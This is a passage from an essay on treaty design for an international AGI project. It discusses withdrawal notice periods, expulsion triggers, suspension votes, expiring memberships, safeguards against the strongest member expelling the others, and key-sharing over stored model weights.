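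*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI an extreme danger. The treaty is meant to postpone such AI, possibly for decades. A state that withdraws must give up its AI infrastructure and remains open to protective action by the others. These terms address the problem that leaving a treaty releases a state from its promises. But the state would have to hand over its data centres just when it had stopped wanting to cooperate, so the provision depends on the other states' willingness to enforce it.

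Finke considers a different kind of treaty, one that limits the computing power used to train any one model, and recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken about that long, so if a country outside the treaty suddenly started building one, members could withdraw in time to stay ahead.

A four-month notice period would give the remaining members of a joint project time to change keys and move work elsewhere, but it would also give the departing member time to copy files. Intelsat's rule that a state loses its rights on the day it gives notice would help prevent this, provided the project also cut off the state's technical access that day.

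### Triggers, suspensions and expiry dates

A government is more likely to believe a threat of expulsion if the treaty specifies what will trigger it. Finke points out that the conditions in AI treaties that everyone can verify tend to be poor measures of what people care about. The same applies to grounds for expulsion. Investigators can often establish whether a state ran a secret training project or copied the weights, but a slow takeover of the courts would be as hard to establish as it was in Hungary.

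The founders could ask an independent panel to judge the slower cases. Finke considers expert councils for a related purpose, deciding when AI has become safe enough to relax a treaty's limits. He expects that governments might disagree with the experts' priorities and see them as a threat to their sovereignty, and so be less willing to join. A panel that only established the facts and left the penalty to the members would be easier for governments to accept.

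For clear breaches, the treaty could suspend a member without an initial vote, as Intelsat did when members fell behind on payments. An AGI project could block a state's access to weights, code and computing power as soon as inspectors confirmed a breach, and require a vote to restore it. The state's allies would then have to win a vote to restore access rather than just block a vote to suspend it, so a pact like the one between Poland and Hungary would not protect the state. Quick suspension would also limit how much the state could copy while the other members argued.

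Membership could also expire every few years unless the others voted to renew it. Abstentions would then count against the member, whereas at CERN abstentions kept the institute at Dubna in.

If memberships in MacAskill's project expired automatically and all shares carried votes, no renewal could reach two-thirds of the equity without the United States. The United States could then remove any member by doing nothing, even if all eight other founders objected. Automatic expiry would be much safer if each founder had one vote on renewals.

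Another weakness of fixed dates, according to Finke, is that developers who expect a limit on AI to lapse can spend the last months preparing to expand. A member that expected the others to drop it could likewise spend its final year hiring engineers, saving model outputs and building data centres. Shorter terms would reduce what it could gather in each term, but would keep the members negotiating almost constantly.

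### Could the strongest member abuse the power?

MacAskill thinks that most of the gains from an international project would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. A power to expel members could undermine those limits. The governments most likely to annoy the strongest member are those that exercise the checks the project was supposed to provide, by refusing to unlock the weights, objecting to a deployment or demanding another safety test. Under the draft treaty, an American president with enough of the votes could expel those governments one at a time.

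Requiring the votes of two-thirds of the founders to expel a member helps, but it gives less protection than it appears to if the number of votes needed falls as members leave. Six of the nine founders could expel the other three. Four of those six could then expel two more, and three of the remaining four could expel another. Three governments would then control the project, and every expulsion would have followed the two-thirds rule.

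The founders could prevent this by permanently fixing the number of votes needed for expulsion at six and requiring all of them to agree to any change. Expulsions would then stop after the third, because a fourth would need the accused's own vote. The founders could also require six shares of the key, however few states remained. The project would become easier to paralyse as it shrank, but a project that has expelled a third of its founders probably has a problem that more expulsions will not fix.

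Members could also be tempted to expel a state for financial gain. When a member left Intelsat under the 1964 rules, the others took over its share in proportion to their own. Even 1.9% of a project that owned AGI could be worth an enormous amount, and members should not profit from voting someone out. The treaty could require them to buy out the expelled state or hold its equity in trust until it returned. The trust would also give a later, better government something to reclaim, much as the EU's frozen funds did in Hungary.

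The other objection is that states may not join a project that can expel them. Governments joining MacAskill's project would give up their own frontier training and come to rely on models they do not control. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership because they fear that a foreign supplier could cut off mid-sized countries, so their plan guarantees members access. A power of expulsion makes that guarantee conditional. Nervous members might keep spare chips and a national team of engineers as insurance, which would allow them to reproduce more on their own and so weaken the threat of expulsion.

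But if the treaty includes no power to expel members, a government will be slower to share weights and methods with partners it can never remove, and may prefer to build AGI alone. The United States needs partners least, so it has the most reason to act this way. Smaller states would have more reason to accept the risk of being expelled if the treaty listed the grounds for expulsion, guaranteed a hearing and required six founders to agree.

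None of these rules would make it possible to remove the United States. The other founders could refuse to supply chip-making equipment, and any four could refuse to unlock the stored weights. That might stop the Americans from using a new model that nobody had yet decrypted. If the model was already running in American data centres, the others would depend on switches that the American government could try to disable.
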